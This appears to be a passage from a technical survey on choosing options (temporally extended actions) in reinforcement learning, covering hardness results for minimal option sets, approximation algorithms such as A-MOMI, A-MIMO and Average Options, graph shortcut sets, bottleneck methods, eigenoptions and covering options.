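Two of the links allow only one pair each, so London needs $a_1$, Paris needs $b_2$, Leeds needs $a_3$ and Lyon needs $b_1$. For the link between London and Lyon, the pair $a_2$ and $b_3$ would take two more installations. The pair $a_3$ and $b_1$ takes only one, because Lyon already has $b_1$, so the total is five.

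The proof turns this into a planning task by giving each office a goal and each possible installation two consecutive states that lead to its office's goal. Reaching any goal gives a reward of 1, with no discount, so every true value is 1. Each link also has a state, with one action for each compatible pair of installations. That action takes the agent to the first state of one installation or the other, each with probability 0.5. The example has 21 states: three for the links, 14 for the seven possible installations, and four goals.

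The cap is again two passes, and only the link states are late. On pass 2, the value of a link state is

$$V_2(\text{link}) = \max_{(a,b)}\;\big[\,0.5\,V_1(a) + 0.5\,V_1(b)\,\big]$$

where $a$ and $b$ stand for the first states of the two installations. On pass 1, such a state has value 1 if it has a point option to its office's goal, and 0 otherwise. The average is 1 only if both installations have their options, and one option alone gives 0.5. So the average over outcomes acts as the "and", and the maximum over actions acts as the "or". Choosing an option from an installation's first state corresponds to making that installation, and the smallest option set in the example has five options.

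With separate goals, no point option can start at a link state, because the first move might lead to either of two goals. Jinnai and colleagues remark that merging all the goals into one requires no other change. However, merging them allows an option from a link state to the shared goal, which is enough for that link by itself. Two installation options can replace each such option, so the replacement at most doubles the size of a smallest set. The bound for Min-Rep is so large that this factor of two doesn't matter.

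### How large is the larger bound?

Assuming that some problems in NP cannot be solved in quasi-polynomial time, Kortsarz proved that no polynomial-time algorithm for Min-Rep can guarantee a solution within a factor of $2^{(\log n)^{1-\delta}}$ of the optimum, for any $\delta > 0$. The reduction carries this bound over to the smallest-set problem for stochastic tasks. A quasi-polynomial running time, such as $n^{\log n}$, can grow faster than any polynomial but grows much more slowly than $2^n$. The assumption is therefore stronger than P ≠ NP, but most complexity theorists accept it too.

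| Task and available options | A polynomial-time algorithm cannot guarantee a factor below | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, all point options | order $\log n$ | P ≠ NP |
| Stochastic, all point options | $2^{(\log n)^{1-\delta}}$ for any $\delta > 0$ | NP problems do not all have quasi-polynomial algorithms |
| Deterministic or stochastic, options from a supplied list | $2^{(\log n)^{1-\delta}}$ for any $\delta > 0$ | NP problems do not all have quasi-polynomial algorithms |

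For any fixed $\delta$ above 0, the expression eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$, including $\sqrt{n}$, so the theorem does not exclude a polynomial-time algorithm with factor $\sqrt{n}$. On a task with 1,000 states where three options would do, such an algorithm could return up to 94, which is poor but much better than 1,000. Jinnai and colleagues call the expression only slightly smaller than $n$, which it would equal if $\delta$ were 0. They overstate the theorem when they conclude that, roughly speaking, no polynomial-time algorithm improves on the trivial one, which returns every candidate option.

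However, the expression can stay close to $n$ until $n$ is very large. With $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 242 at $n = 1{,}000$ and about 28,000 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, and it falls below $\sqrt{n}$ only when $n$ exceeds $2^{1024}$. With $\delta = 0.5$, it is about 9 at $n = 1{,}000$, slightly more than the natural logarithm. The theorem holds for every $\delta$ but only as $n$ grows without limit, so these figures are not predictions for real tasks. The theorem still separates stochastic tasks from deterministic tasks with all point options. Jinnai and colleagues have an algorithm with a factor of order $\log n$ for the deterministic case, but the bound rules out any such guarantee for stochastic tasks, under the assumption in the table.

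### Choosing from a supplied list

The larger bound applies even when moves never fail if the options must come from a supplied list of candidates, as when an engineer picks from existing controllers. The proof again uses Min-Rep, but the "and" comes from using two options in sequence. Each candidate option stands for one installation. An option for an office on the left can start at every link of that office and takes the agent to a state for the chosen program. From there, a primitive action leads to a state for any compatible program on the right, and an option for that program takes the agent to the goal.

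A link meets the cap of three passes if the agent can get from it to the goal in three decisions: an option, a primitive action and another option. A route missing either option takes at least four decisions. The "or" comes from the agent's choice between routes, since one route with both options is enough.

Two features of the list make this possible. Its options can start in several states, so one option serves every link of an office, as one installation does. The list also leaves out the simplest remedy, a point option straight from each link to the goal. If the planner could use any point option on the same deterministic task, the logarithmic guarantee would apply again. Ready-made controllers save the engineer from building options, but they may make it harder to find the smallest set. The proof also assumes that the list contains at least one set that meets the cap.

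This distinction explains a conflict between two versions of the theorem. *Skill Discovery with Well-Defined Objectives (Appendix)* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2019) states the larger bound for deterministic tasks with point options. A few pages later, it proves that an algorithm achieves a factor of order $\log n$ on the same tasks. Both statements could hold only if every problem in NP had a quasi-polynomial algorithm. But the proof of the larger bound uses a supplied list of options with several starting states. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019 states that bound for supplied lists, proves it separately for stochastic tasks, and keeps only the logarithmic bound for deterministic tasks with point options. The ICML version is therefore the better source to cite for the hardness result.

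### What remains feasible

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some cases are easy. The smallest set is easy to find in the corridor, and also in any deterministic task with a single rewarding goal, starting values of zero, and exactly one best action in every state, provided the error allowed is too small for a second-best route to count. Each state in such a task has one best route to the goal, and the routes merge as they approach it. A simple procedure then finds the smallest set for a cap of $\ell$ passes. It takes the late state farthest from the goal, follows its route for $\ell - 1$ steps, and adds an option from there to the goal. It repeats this with the states that are still late until none remain. In the corridor with a cap of four, this gives options from distances 9 and 5, which is the best pair.

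The method works because any option that rescues the farthest state must start somewhere on that first stretch of its route, and an option that starts at the end of the stretch rescues the most other states. This no longer holds when there are several equally good routes, because options on different routes can rescue different groups of states. Such ties occur for the elements in the set-cover task and in most grids, where going right and then up is as good as going up and then right.

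Brute-force search can also find small sets. Jinnai and colleagues show that some optimal set consists entirely of options that end at the goal, so a search only has to try sets of starting states. With 100 possible starting states, there are 3,921,225 sets of four. A computer that tested 1,000 sets per second would finish in 65 minutes. If the search also had to try every ending state, there would be about $4 \times 10^{14}$ sets. For any fixed set size $k$, the number of sets of starting states grows no faster than $n^k$, which is polynomial in the number of possible starting states $n$.

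This search quickly becomes impractical as $k$ grows, because $k$ is the exponent. The same 100 starting states give about $1.86 \times 10^{11}$ sets of eight, and the same computer would need almost six years to check them. In experiments on an 11 × 11 four-rooms grid and an open 9 × 9 grid, Jinnai and colleagues could find optimal sets of up to four options within ten minutes, but no larger ones. A cleverer search might do better on particular grids, but complexity theorists expect that no general algorithm for set cover keeps the exponent of $n$ fixed as $k$ grows. The reduction leaves $k$ unchanged, so the same expectation applies to options.

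Running value iteration is a quick way to check that a given set of six options lets planning finish within ten passes. Confirming that no set of five would do so is much harder, because it means ruling out every such set.

Solving the task takes polynomial time, so finding the smallest set of options to speed up planning can be harder than planning without any. In the set-cover task, an agent would be searching for a very small set to save one pass out of three. NP-hardness is therefore an obstacle to any method meant to guarantee the smallest set on every task, or in the stochastic case even a set reasonably close to it. It doesn't prevent an agent from solving a task or finding options that help, and a learned set can be several times larger than necessary and still save most of the planning time.

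### Several tasks and other objectives

Planning for a distribution of tasks is NP-hard because it includes the single-task problem as a special case. If a distribution puts all its probability on one task, the average number of passes is the number for that task, so a fast method for all distributions would also solve the single-task problem quickly. Jinnai and colleagues give the same argument for supplied lists, since one possible list contains every point option.

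Arguments of this kind show only that the broader problem is at least as hard in the worst case. They do not show how hard it is for distributions spread over many different tasks, which are the ones that matter to a long-lived agent. Such a distribution might be easier or harder than its individual tasks. The two-goal corridor, for example, was trivial with "walk to the left end" and "walk to the right end" on the list.

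Changing the objective doesn't necessarily avoid the difficulty. Klissarov and colleagues report that choosing options to minimise cover time, the measure for exploration, is also NP-hard. For planning between any two states, Ivanov and colleagues translate the choice of options into a version of the k-medians problem, where a company places $k$ warehouses to minimise the total distance to its customers. This translation allows k-medians algorithms to be used for choosing options. Although k-medians is NP-hard, the translation doesn't prove that the option problem is hard, because that would require translating k-medians into the option problem.

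In the abstract of their ICML paper, Jinnai and colleagues call their theorem "the first such complexity result for option discovery". However, Ivanov and colleagues write that Brunskill and Li had also found option discovery to be NP-hard five years earlier, in *PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2014). The abstract of that paper announces an analysis of sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs to learn over a lifetime of tasks, and an algorithm for reducing it. It mentions no hardness result, so the only support for crediting Brunskill and Li is one sentence by Ivanov and colleagues. Even if they are right, the earlier result would concern the amount of experience needed, rather than the number of planning passes. Jinnai and colleagues therefore have a good claim to the first hardness proof for planning time, but a weaker claim to the first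 for option discovery in general.

### Shortcuts in graphs

In a deterministic task, a point option works like an extra edge in the state graph that lets the planner cross a long path in one step. Graph theorists call a set of such edges a shortcut set. They study these sets mostly for parallel and distributed computing, and have published several new results since 2025. The standard definition, given in *On the Communication Complexity of Shortcut Set Computation* (2026), allows an added edge only between two nodes that a path already connects, just as an option can only take the agent where primitive actions could. With the added edges, every such pair must be within $D$ steps of each other.

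Much of this research concerns how small $D$ can be when the number of added edges, or shortcuts, is roughly the number of nodes $n$ or of existing edges $m$. According to *Better Diameter Bounds for Efficient Shortcuts and a Structural Criterion for Constructiveness* (2026), about $n$ shortcuts can always reduce $D$ to the order of $n^{1/3}$, but for some graphs even about $m$ shortcuts cannot reduce it below the order of $n^{2/9}$. For a million nodes, $n^{1/3}$ is 100 and $n^{2/9}$ is about 22. The lower limit has risen since *Diameter Shortcut Sets on Temporal Graphs* (2025) gave it as $n^{1/5}$, which is about 16 for a million nodes.

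These bounds describe what a large number of shortcuts can achieve for all pairs of nodes in the worst graph, so they do not tighten those of Jinnai and colleagues, which concern the smallest set for a given graph. With a single goal, $n$ options, one from each state, are already enough to finish planning in one pass. Graph results on finding the fewest shortcuts for a given graph are more relevant. *Diameter Shortcut Sets on Temporal Graphs* credits Elkin and Peleg with an algorithm whose approximation factor is of order $\log n$ when every connected pair must come within two steps. For a general distance $d$, the paper describes an algorithm with a factor of order $n/d^2$, which is a weak guarantee when $d$ is small.

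*On the Complexity of the Minimum-($k,\rho$)-Shortcut Problem* (2026) gives the closest parallel to the set-cover proof. It studies how to add the fewest shortcuts that bring the $\rho$ nearest neighbours of every node within $k$ steps of it. The paper proves that this is hard to approximate for every $k \geq 2$ by a reduction from hitting set, which is set cover with the roles of elements and subsets exchanged. It also proves that when several neighbours are equally near, even deciding which of them to count among the $\rho$ nearest is hard in general. The problem is thus hard for much the same reason for graphs as for options, but the shortcuts must serve many destinations for each node, so the theorem does not transfer directly to a task with one goal.

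Researchers who study shortcuts also have to deal with the work of building them, which the pass count does not include. *On the Communication Complexity of Shortcut Set Computation* notes that it is not yet clear how a decentralised system could build the best known shortcut sets without using up the savings they bring.

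## Algorithms with a guaranteed distance from the best set

Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, but Jinnai and colleagues give two approximate algorithms with guarantees for tasks in which moves never fail. A-MOMI addresses the smallest-set problem and A-MIMO addresses the fewest-passes problem. The researchers' hardness proof translated set cover into planning, whereas these algorithms translate planning into covering problems that already have good approximate methods. A third algorithm, Average Options, is for tasks in which the goal changes.

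### A-MOMI: covering the late states

A-MOMI applies to tasks with exactly one goal, which every optimal policy eventually reaches, and in which the agent cannot collect endless reward by going round in circles. If a task has several goals, we can add one more state and let all the goals lead to it. Given a cap of $\ell$ passes, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For every pair of states $s$ and $s'$, compute the pass on which $s$ gets its correct value if the planner has a point option from $s'$ to the goal.
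2. For each $s'$, list the states that this option rescues, meaning those that miss the cap without options and meet it with this one.
3. Pick the starting state with the longest list, cross the rescued states off all the other lists, and repeat until no state is late.
4. Add a point option to the goal from each starting state picked.

The third step is the standard greedy algorithm for set cover. It can miss the best set, as the earlier example with six elements shows. In that example, the subsets were X = {1, 2, 3}, Y = {4, 5, 6} and Z = {2, 3, 4, 5}, the cap was two passes, and options from X and Y were enough.

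| Option to the goal from | Late states it rescues at the start | Late states it rescues after Z |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Y | 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| An element | that element | that element, if it is 1 or 6 |

The greedy algorithm picks Z first because Z has the longest list. No single option covers both of the remaining elements, 1 and 6, so the algorithm ends with three options when two would be enough. Each pick still reduces the number of late states. The first cuts it from six to two, although planning still takes three passes.

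The size of the greedy set has a limit. Suppose there are $m$ late states and the smallest set has $k$ options. Those $k$ options rescue all the late states between them, so at any stage at least one of them rescues at least $1/k$ of the states that are still late. The greedy pick does at least as well. After $t$ picks, the number of late states is therefore at most

$$m\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{t} < m\,e^{-t/k}$$

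When $t$ reaches $k \ln m$, this is less than one, so no late states remain. With 1,000 late states and a smallest set of three options, A-MOMI returns at most 21.

Greedy picking can do about as badly as the guarantee allows. Take 1,022 elements split into two halves of 511, with one subset for each half. Add nine non-overlapping subsets of 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 2 elements, each drawn equally from both halves. The largest covers one more element than either half, so the algorithm picks it first, and after each pick the next largest again covers one more new element than either half does. The algorithm therefore picks all nine, although the two halves would cover everything. The guarantee is better on many tasks, because the factor depends on how many late states one option can rescue. If no option rescues more than 20, the factor is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/20$, about 3.6, however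 large the task is.

Jinnai and colleagues note that a better algorithm for set cover would also improve A-MOMI. But they cite a 2014 proof by Dinur and Steurer that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for set cover can guarantee an approximation factor noticeably below $\ln n$, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

As published, A-MOMI considers only late states as starting points for options. In the six-element task, the late states are the elements themselves, and an option from one element helps no other, so the published algorithm would return six options. The logarithmic guarantee requires every state to be a possible starting point, so implementations should consider them all.

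When moves are random, A-MOMI still meets the cap, but it can choose far too many options because its first step tests each option alone. In an earlier example, a state led to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.5 each, and it became correct by pass 2 only if both $s_1$ and $s_2$ had options. Suppose 100 states lead to $s_1$ and $s_2$ in this way. Options at $s_1$ and $s_2$ would together make all 100 states correct by pass 2, but neither option alone would make any of them correct by then, so A-MOMI adds a separate option for each of the 100 states.

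### A-MIMO: placing a fixed number of options

The fewest-passes problem, which fixes the number of options at $k$, resembles the k-center problem, in which a town places $k$ fire stations to minimize the longest distance from any house to its nearest station. In the asymmetric version, some streets are one-way, so the trip from A to B may be longer than the trip back. Planning requires this version. In the corridor, for example, an option from distance 7 makes distance 9 correct on pass 3, but an option from distance 9 doesn't make distance 7 correct any sooner.

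Jinnai and colleagues illustrate the problem with six states. One route runs from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and another from $s_3$ to $s_4$. Both continue to $s_5$, then $s_6$, then the goal. The table below gives the pass on which each state's value becomes correct. The paper's distances are one lower, because it gives an option's starting state a distance of 0, although that state takes one pass.

| Options start at | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | $s_6$ | Passes needed |
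|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| $s_2$ | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| $s_5$ | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $s_5$, $s_2$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $s_2$, $s_4$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The best single option starts at $s_5$, where the routes meet, and reduces planning from four passes to three. The best pair of options starts at $s_2$ and $s_4$ and reduces it to two. If we begin with the option at $s_5$ and then add the best second option, planning stays at three passes, because the second option can help only one of the two branches. We would need a third option to get to two passes.

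A-MIMO therefore runs an algorithm for asymmetric k-center, published by Archer in 2001, on the distances instead of building the set one option at a time. It then adds an option to the goal from each centre the algorithm picks. In deterministic tasks, the number of passes is within a factor of order $\log^* k$ of the best possible. Here $\log^*$ counts how many times we must take the logarithm before the result is 1 or less. With logarithms to base 2, 65,536 becomes 16, then 4, then 2, then 1, so $\log^*$ of 65,536 is 4. It is 5 for all larger numbers up to $2^{65{,}536}$, so it is at most 5 for any set a computer could store.

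"Of order" allows a constant multiplier, and the proof does not give its value, so A-MIMO is not guaranteed to be within a factor of 5. When there are only a few options, the multiplier matters more than $\log^*$ does.

Archer's algorithm often stops before it has used all $k$ centres. To fill the remaining places, A-MIMO tries every group of about $\log k$ further options, keeps the group that reduces the passes most, and repeats. The number of groups grows like $n^{\log k}$, which is faster than any polynomial if $k$ grows with the number of states, although Jinnai and colleagues state that this step takes polynomial time. With 1,000 possible starting states, there are about 500,000 groups when $k = 4$ (pairs) and about 41 billion when $k = 16$ (groups of four). Without this step, A-MIMO runs in polynomial time and its guarantee is no weaker.

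### Why every option runs to the goal

Both algorithms consider only options that end at the goal, since a single task always has an optimal set made up of such options. An option that ends at the goal gives its starting state the correct value after one pass, whereas an option that ends elsewhere can do so only after the state where it ends has its correct value.

In the twelve-state corridor, three options that lead to the goal from distances 4, 7 and 10 reduce planning to three passes. If we instead chain the options, so that one runs from distance 10 to 7, the next from 7 to 4 and the last from 4 to the goal, planning takes five passes. The value at distance 4 is correct on pass 1, at distance 7 on pass 2, at distance 10 on pass 3 and at the far end on pass 5.

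The relay is slower, but its three options cover only 10 steps in total, while the three that run to the goal cover 21 and repeat one another near the end. Parts of the relay are also useful for other goals. If other rooms opened off the corridor, an agent heading for one of them could still use the stretch from 10 to 7, whereas an option that runs to the goal might carry it past the door.

Ending every option at the goal is thus fine for a single task but a poor way to design reusable options. Building options that end at the goal requires part of the solution, and if the goal moves, we have to recompute both the starting states and the routes.

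### Using the algorithms as yardsticks

Jinnai and colleagues say that their algorithms are harder to run than the original planning problem and so are "not practical for planning". Their proof allows for solving the task once for every state, so choosing the options in a task with 1,000 states could take as much computation as planning 1,000 times. They propose instead to use the algorithms to judge options from faster methods that have no guarantees. If such a method does better than A-MIMO on a deterministic task, its options are also within A-MIMO's guaranteed distance of the best possible.

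Abel calls finding a set smaller than A-MOMI's strong evidence that the set is close to optimal, but how strong it is depends on how tight the guarantee is. If A-MOMI's set may be up to seven times the optimal size, a smaller set is proven only to be less than seven times the optimal size, and only for the tested task.

A lower limit on the size of the smallest set would give a better test, and A-MOMI computes what we need to calculate one. In a deterministic task, the limit is the number of late states divided by the length of the longest list, rounded up. In the six-element example, six states are late and no option rescues more than four, so any set that meets the cap has at least two options. If a method returned two options that meet the cap, we would know without a search that no smaller set does.

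Jinnai and colleagues ran both algorithms on the four-rooms and open 9 × 9 grids, for which they had exact optimal sets of up to four options. The approximate algorithms took a few minutes for any number of options. Planning took slightly more passes with A-MIMO's options than with the optimal ones, and Abel reports that A-MOMI's sets were similar in quality to the smallest possible. In the four rooms, the options in both the best pair and A-MIMO's pair started in the two left-hand rooms, about ten steps from the goal in the top right corner. With four options, both sets had roughly one in each room.

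We can work out the best results on the open grid by hand if moves never fail and the goal is in a corner. The opposite corner is 16 steps away, so planning takes 16 passes without options, 11 with the best single option and 9 with the best pair. One option halves the number of passes in a corridor. It saves less on an open grid because it helps only cells with a shortest route through its starting point, and cells near the two far edges often have no such route.

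These tests are encouraging for small sets of options on small grids, but they cannot rule out a larger gap when the best set has dozens of options.

### Average Options: when any state can be the goal

A-MIMO works for one goal only. Average Options, the algorithm by Ivanov and colleagues, drops the fixed goal and shortens journeys between all pairs of states. Each of its options is a two-way link between two states and counts as a single step. The aim is to choose the links that minimise the average distance

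$$\frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{s'} d(s,s')$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $s'$, links included. In the basic version, moves never fail and the agent can undo every move.

The choice of links becomes k-medians with penalties, a version of the warehouse problem in which the company may leave a customer unserved and pay a fixed fee instead. The algorithm has four steps:

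1. Compute the distances between all pairs of states without options.
2. For every pair of states $u$ and $v$, place one customer at $u$ and one at $v$. Set the fee for leaving either of them unserved at $d(u,v) - 2$.
3. Choose $k+1$ states as warehouses with an approximate algorithm for k-medians with penalties.
4. Make one of these states the hub, and link each of the others to it with a two-way option.

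A long journey then consists of single steps to the nearest linked state, one or two options through the hub, and single steps to the destination. The fee represents the number of steps the journey would take using single steps alone, minus the two steps that the options would take.

Suppose any cell can be the goal in a corridor of 13 cells, numbered 0 to 12. If cell 6 is the hub and options link it to cells 2 and 10, the journey from one end to the other takes six decisions (two steps, two options and two more steps) instead of twelve. The average distance falls from 4.31 to 2.58, and the number of planning passes, averaged over the 13 goals, falls from 9.23 to 5.

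Ivanov and colleagues call their guarantee a $(4\alpha, 2)$-approximation. If the algorithm may use up to $2k-1$ options (hence the 2), its average distance is at most $4\alpha$ times that of the best $k$ options. With seven options, for example, the comparison is with the best four. Here $\alpha$ is the approximation factor of the k-medians algorithm in the third step. It is below 2 for the algorithm in the theoretical analysis, so $4\alpha$ is just under 8, and it is 5 for the faster algorithm in the experiments, so $4\alpha$ is 20.

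The factors come from the hub, the way distances are counted, and the approximate k-medians algorithm. The best $k$ options have up to $2k$ endpoints. Linking these to one hub takes up to $2k-1$ options and at most doubles the distances, because two options through the hub replace each original one. Counting the distances for a journey's two customers separately can double the total again, and the k-medians algorithm contributes the factor $\alpha$.

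On small tasks, adding no options can already satisfy this guarantee. In the open 9 × 9 grid, the average distance without options is 5.93. Different states are always at least one step apart, so no set of options can bring the average below 0.99. Adding no options is therefore within a factor of 6 of the best possible result, while the guarantee allows a factor of almost 8 in theory and 20 in the experiments. The guarantee becomes useful only when distances are much longer.

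The connection between average distance and planning time is also loose. The number of passes needed for a goal depends on the farthest state, whereas the average distance counts all states equally. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the sum of the largest distances, one for each goal, is smaller than the sum of all distances, but the second sum can be larger by a factor close to the number of states. In the 13-cell corridor with its two options, the bound is about 34 passes per goal, although 5 are enough.

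Average Options approximately minimises the average distance, which usually falls together with planning time. Klissarov and colleagues describe it less exactly, as minimising expected planning time. In a large hall with one long, narrow dead end, options within the hall would shorten most journeys and so greatly reduce the average distance. But if the goal were in the hall, the number of planning passes would still depend on the few cells at the bottom of the dead end.

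Counting each option as one step causes a smaller discrepancy. In the 13-cell corridor, this count puts cell 5 two steps from cell 2, because the agent can step to the hub at cell 6 and take the option back to cell 2. This detour covers five cells instead of three, so its discounted value is too low, and cell 5 gets its correct value only on pass 3. Counting such detours as savings would give an average of 4.69 passes instead of 5.

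The method extends to random moves as long as the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The distance between two states is then the expected number of steps from one to the other and back.

Like A-MOMI, Average Options requires a lot of computation before planning starts. Computing the distances between all pairs of states amounts to solving the task for every possible goal. Ivanov and colleagues give the total running time as order $n^2 \log n + n^3$, and the second step creates almost two million customers for a task with 1,000 states. They also offer a version that needs less computation, Fast Average Options, which uses ordinary k-medians with one customer per state but has no guarantee.

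### Tests of Average Options

Ivanov and colleagues tested their method on four tasks with few enough states to list: the 9 × 9 grid, grids with two and four rooms, and the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. For each set of options, they ran value iteration once for every possible goal and averaged the number of passes. Average Options consistently needed fewer passes than two earlier methods, Covering Options and eigenoptions. The fast version gave mixed results but tended to beat both as the tasks grew larger.

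The options each method chose suggest why. On the 9 × 9 grid and in the four rooms, the two earlier methods linked corners, while Average Options linked central cells of the open grid and the centres of the four rooms. Links between corners help an agent explore remote places, but few journeys between randomly chosen states pass through a corner. The comparison favours Average Options because it was the only one of the three designed to shorten planning for arbitrary goals. Ivanov and colleagues did not compare it with the best possible sets, so the tests do not show how close to optimal it comes.

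They then turned to two simulated robots with continuous states, which a planner cannot list in full. In Ant U-maze, a four-legged robot walks through a U-shaped maze, and 29 numbers describe its state. In Fetch-Reach, a robot arm has to reach given points. To get a finite graph, they kept a sample of states at least a set distance apart and linked neighbouring ones. They chose 4, 8 or 16 options on this graph and let each option start anywhere in a small region around its starting state, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state.

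The planner in these tests was random shooting. It samples 400 sequences of primitive actions and options, carries out the one that comes closest to the goal by straight-line distance, and repeats this until the robot reaches the goal or the planner has sampled 10,000 actions. Planning time was the number of sampled actions, averaged over 156 start-goal pairs for the maze and 81 for the arm. Fast Average Options needed fewer sampled actions than either earlier method on both robots. The full version needed fewer still, but took more computation to choose its options.

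The planner probably explains part of the result in the maze. The two ends of a U are close in a straight line but far apart along the path, so a planner that follows straight-line distance tends to get stuck against the wall between them. An option that takes the robot around the bend would be especially useful to such a planner. But Fast Average Options also did better with the arm, which has no wall to go around.

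Neither robot test measured passes of value iteration, so the bound on passes does not apply to them. The sample count also leaves out the work of building the graph and training the options. Because the count is capped at 10,000, a journey that failed gets the same count as one that succeeded on the last sample.

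## Choosing sub-behaviours from the shape of the state graph

A-MOMI and Average Options must solve a task, or every possible version of it, before choosing options. A larger family of methods uses only the state graph, whose nodes are states and whose edges are single-step moves. These methods replace the number of planning passes with a property of the graph that is easier to compute, such as which states most routes pass through or which states are farthest apart. The graph contains no rewards, so an agent can use these methods before it has found any reward, and can keep the options when the goal moves. However, the methods do not guarantee a set of options close to the smallest one.

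### Doorways and other bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a small group of states that an agent must pass through to get from one large part of the graph to another. One way to find bottlenecks is to compute each state's betweenness, which measures how often the state lies on shortest routes between other states. Klissarov and colleagues give the formula that Şimşek and Barto used for options in 2008:

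$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes from $s$ to $t$, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$, and the sum leaves out pairs that include $v$ itself. If every weight $w_{st}$ is 1, this is the standard measure from graph theory. Şimşek and Barto instead set the weight to the reward the agent can expect on the way from $s$ to $t$.

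In a symmetrical four-rooms grid, each room has 5 × 5 cells and each shared wall has a one-cell doorway in the middle. Two neighbouring rooms give 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of cells, one from each room, and every shortest route between the cells in a pair uses the shared doorway. Routes between diagonally opposite rooms can go round either way, which adds the equivalent of another 625 pairs to each doorway. Routes that start or end in other doorways add about 50. With all weights at 1 and each pair counted once, a doorway scores about 1,300 out of a possible 5,253. A cell in an outer corner of the grid scores less than 3, because it lies on only a few routes within its own room.

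The cells just inside a doorway score slightly higher than the doorway itself, because they also lie on some routes within the room. This makes little difference in practice, since an option that leads to either takes the agent to the exit.

Other methods find the same places in different ways. Q-Cut finds the weakest set of edges whose removal would separate a start state from a goal. Diverse density picks out states that appear in successful attempts at a task but not in failed ones, so the agent must already have solved the task several times. Q-Cut and betweenness need a graph of the whole task, which is impractical to build when there are too many states to list. L-Cut avoids this by building a small graph from each attempt.

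Hallway options reduced planning in the four rooms to two passes. Options can also speed up planning in an open grid, even though it has no doorways. Klissarov and colleagues say that, with some exceptions, researchers do not understand well how targeting bottlenecks contributes to goals such as faster planning. The user also has to decide how high a state must score before it gets an option.

### Eigenoptions

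Spectral methods describe the whole graph with a matrix, the graph Laplacian. In its simplest form it is $L = D - A$. The matrix $A$ has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring states and 0 elsewhere, and $D$ lists each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal. If we give every state a number $f(s)$, multiplying by $L$ compares each state with its neighbours:

$$(Lf)(s) = \sum_{s' \text{ next to } s} \big(f(s) - f(s')\big)$$

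An eigenvector of $L$ is a set of numbers $e$, not all zero, that this operation only rescales, so that $Le = \lambda e$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If we scale $e$ so that its squares add up to 1, the eigenvalue equals the sum of $(e(s)-e(s'))^2$ over all edges, so an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue changes little between neighbouring states. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every state the same number. In a connected graph, the second eigenvector is the non-constant one that changes most gradually, so its highest and lowest values tend to be at states that are far apart.

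In a corridor of 13 cells, the second eigenvector falls steadily from one end to the other, and its eigenvalue is 0.058. The third is high at both ends and low in the middle, with an eigenvalue of 0.229. Later eigenvectors have more and shorter waves. In the four-room grid, the second and third eigenvectors vary along the two diagonals.

An eigenoption is an option trained to climb one of these patterns. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, by Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2023), gives the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as

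$$r(s,s') = e(s') - e(s)$$

Without discounting, the rewards along a route add up to the eigenvector's value at the end minus its value at the start, so the best policy is to go to the state where that value is highest. The option stops in any state from which no route has a positive total reward, and it can start in every other state. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so each one gives two options. In the corridor, the second eigenvector gives "walk to the left end" and "walk to the right end". With discounting, the third gives "walk to the nearer end" and "walk to the middle".

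This reward changes at almost every step, so learning an eigenoption is easier than learning to reach a distant state that gives the only reward. The options also work over different distances, because those from later eigenvectors tend to be shorter. But the method gives no rule for how many to use. There can be up to twice as many eigenoptions as states, which is more than 100 in the four rooms.

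Using only the first few eigenoptions can make exploration much worse. An agent that starts at one end of the 13-cell corridor and chooses at random among its available moves reaches the middle after 36 decisions on average. Adding the two eigenoptions that lead to the ends raises the average to 2,700, because the agent keeps choosing an option that takes it back to an end. Machado and colleagues found the same effect in the four rooms. With few eigenoptions, a random agent needed far more decisions on average to get from one state to another than with primitive actions alone, but with enough of them it needed fewer.

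### Covering options

Covering options also use the second eigenvector, but their stated objective is to reduce a random walk's expected cover time from the worst starting state. Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019) introduced them in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, a companion to the hardness paper that shares three of its authors.

The link between cover time and the Laplacian is the second smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, known as the algebraic connectivity. It is near 0 when only a few edges hold large parts of the graph together, and it is larger when the graph is well connected. For a graph with $n$ states, a bound that Broder and Karlin published in 1989 gives

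$$\mathbb{E}[C(G)] \le \frac{n^2 \ln n}{\lambda_2}\,\big(1+o(1)\big)$$

where $C(G)$ is the cover time and $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. This bound uses the normalised Laplacian, which adjusts for each state's number of neighbours. Raising $\lambda_2$ lowers the bound, and Jinnai and colleagues do so with a simple loop:

1. Compute the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian.
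2. Find the states with its highest and lowest values, and add a point option in each direction between them.
3. Add the new link to the graph as an edge, and repeat until there are $k$ options.

In the 13-cell corridor, the first round joins the two ends to form a ring. The connectivity of $D - A$ rises from 0.058 to 0.229, and the expected cover time from the middle, the least favourable start, falls from 180 decisions to 78. This count ignores the cells the agent passes while crossing the new link, although a crossing takes 12 moves and visits every cell. If we count moves and include those cells, the average cover time over all starting cells falls from 166 moves to about 44.

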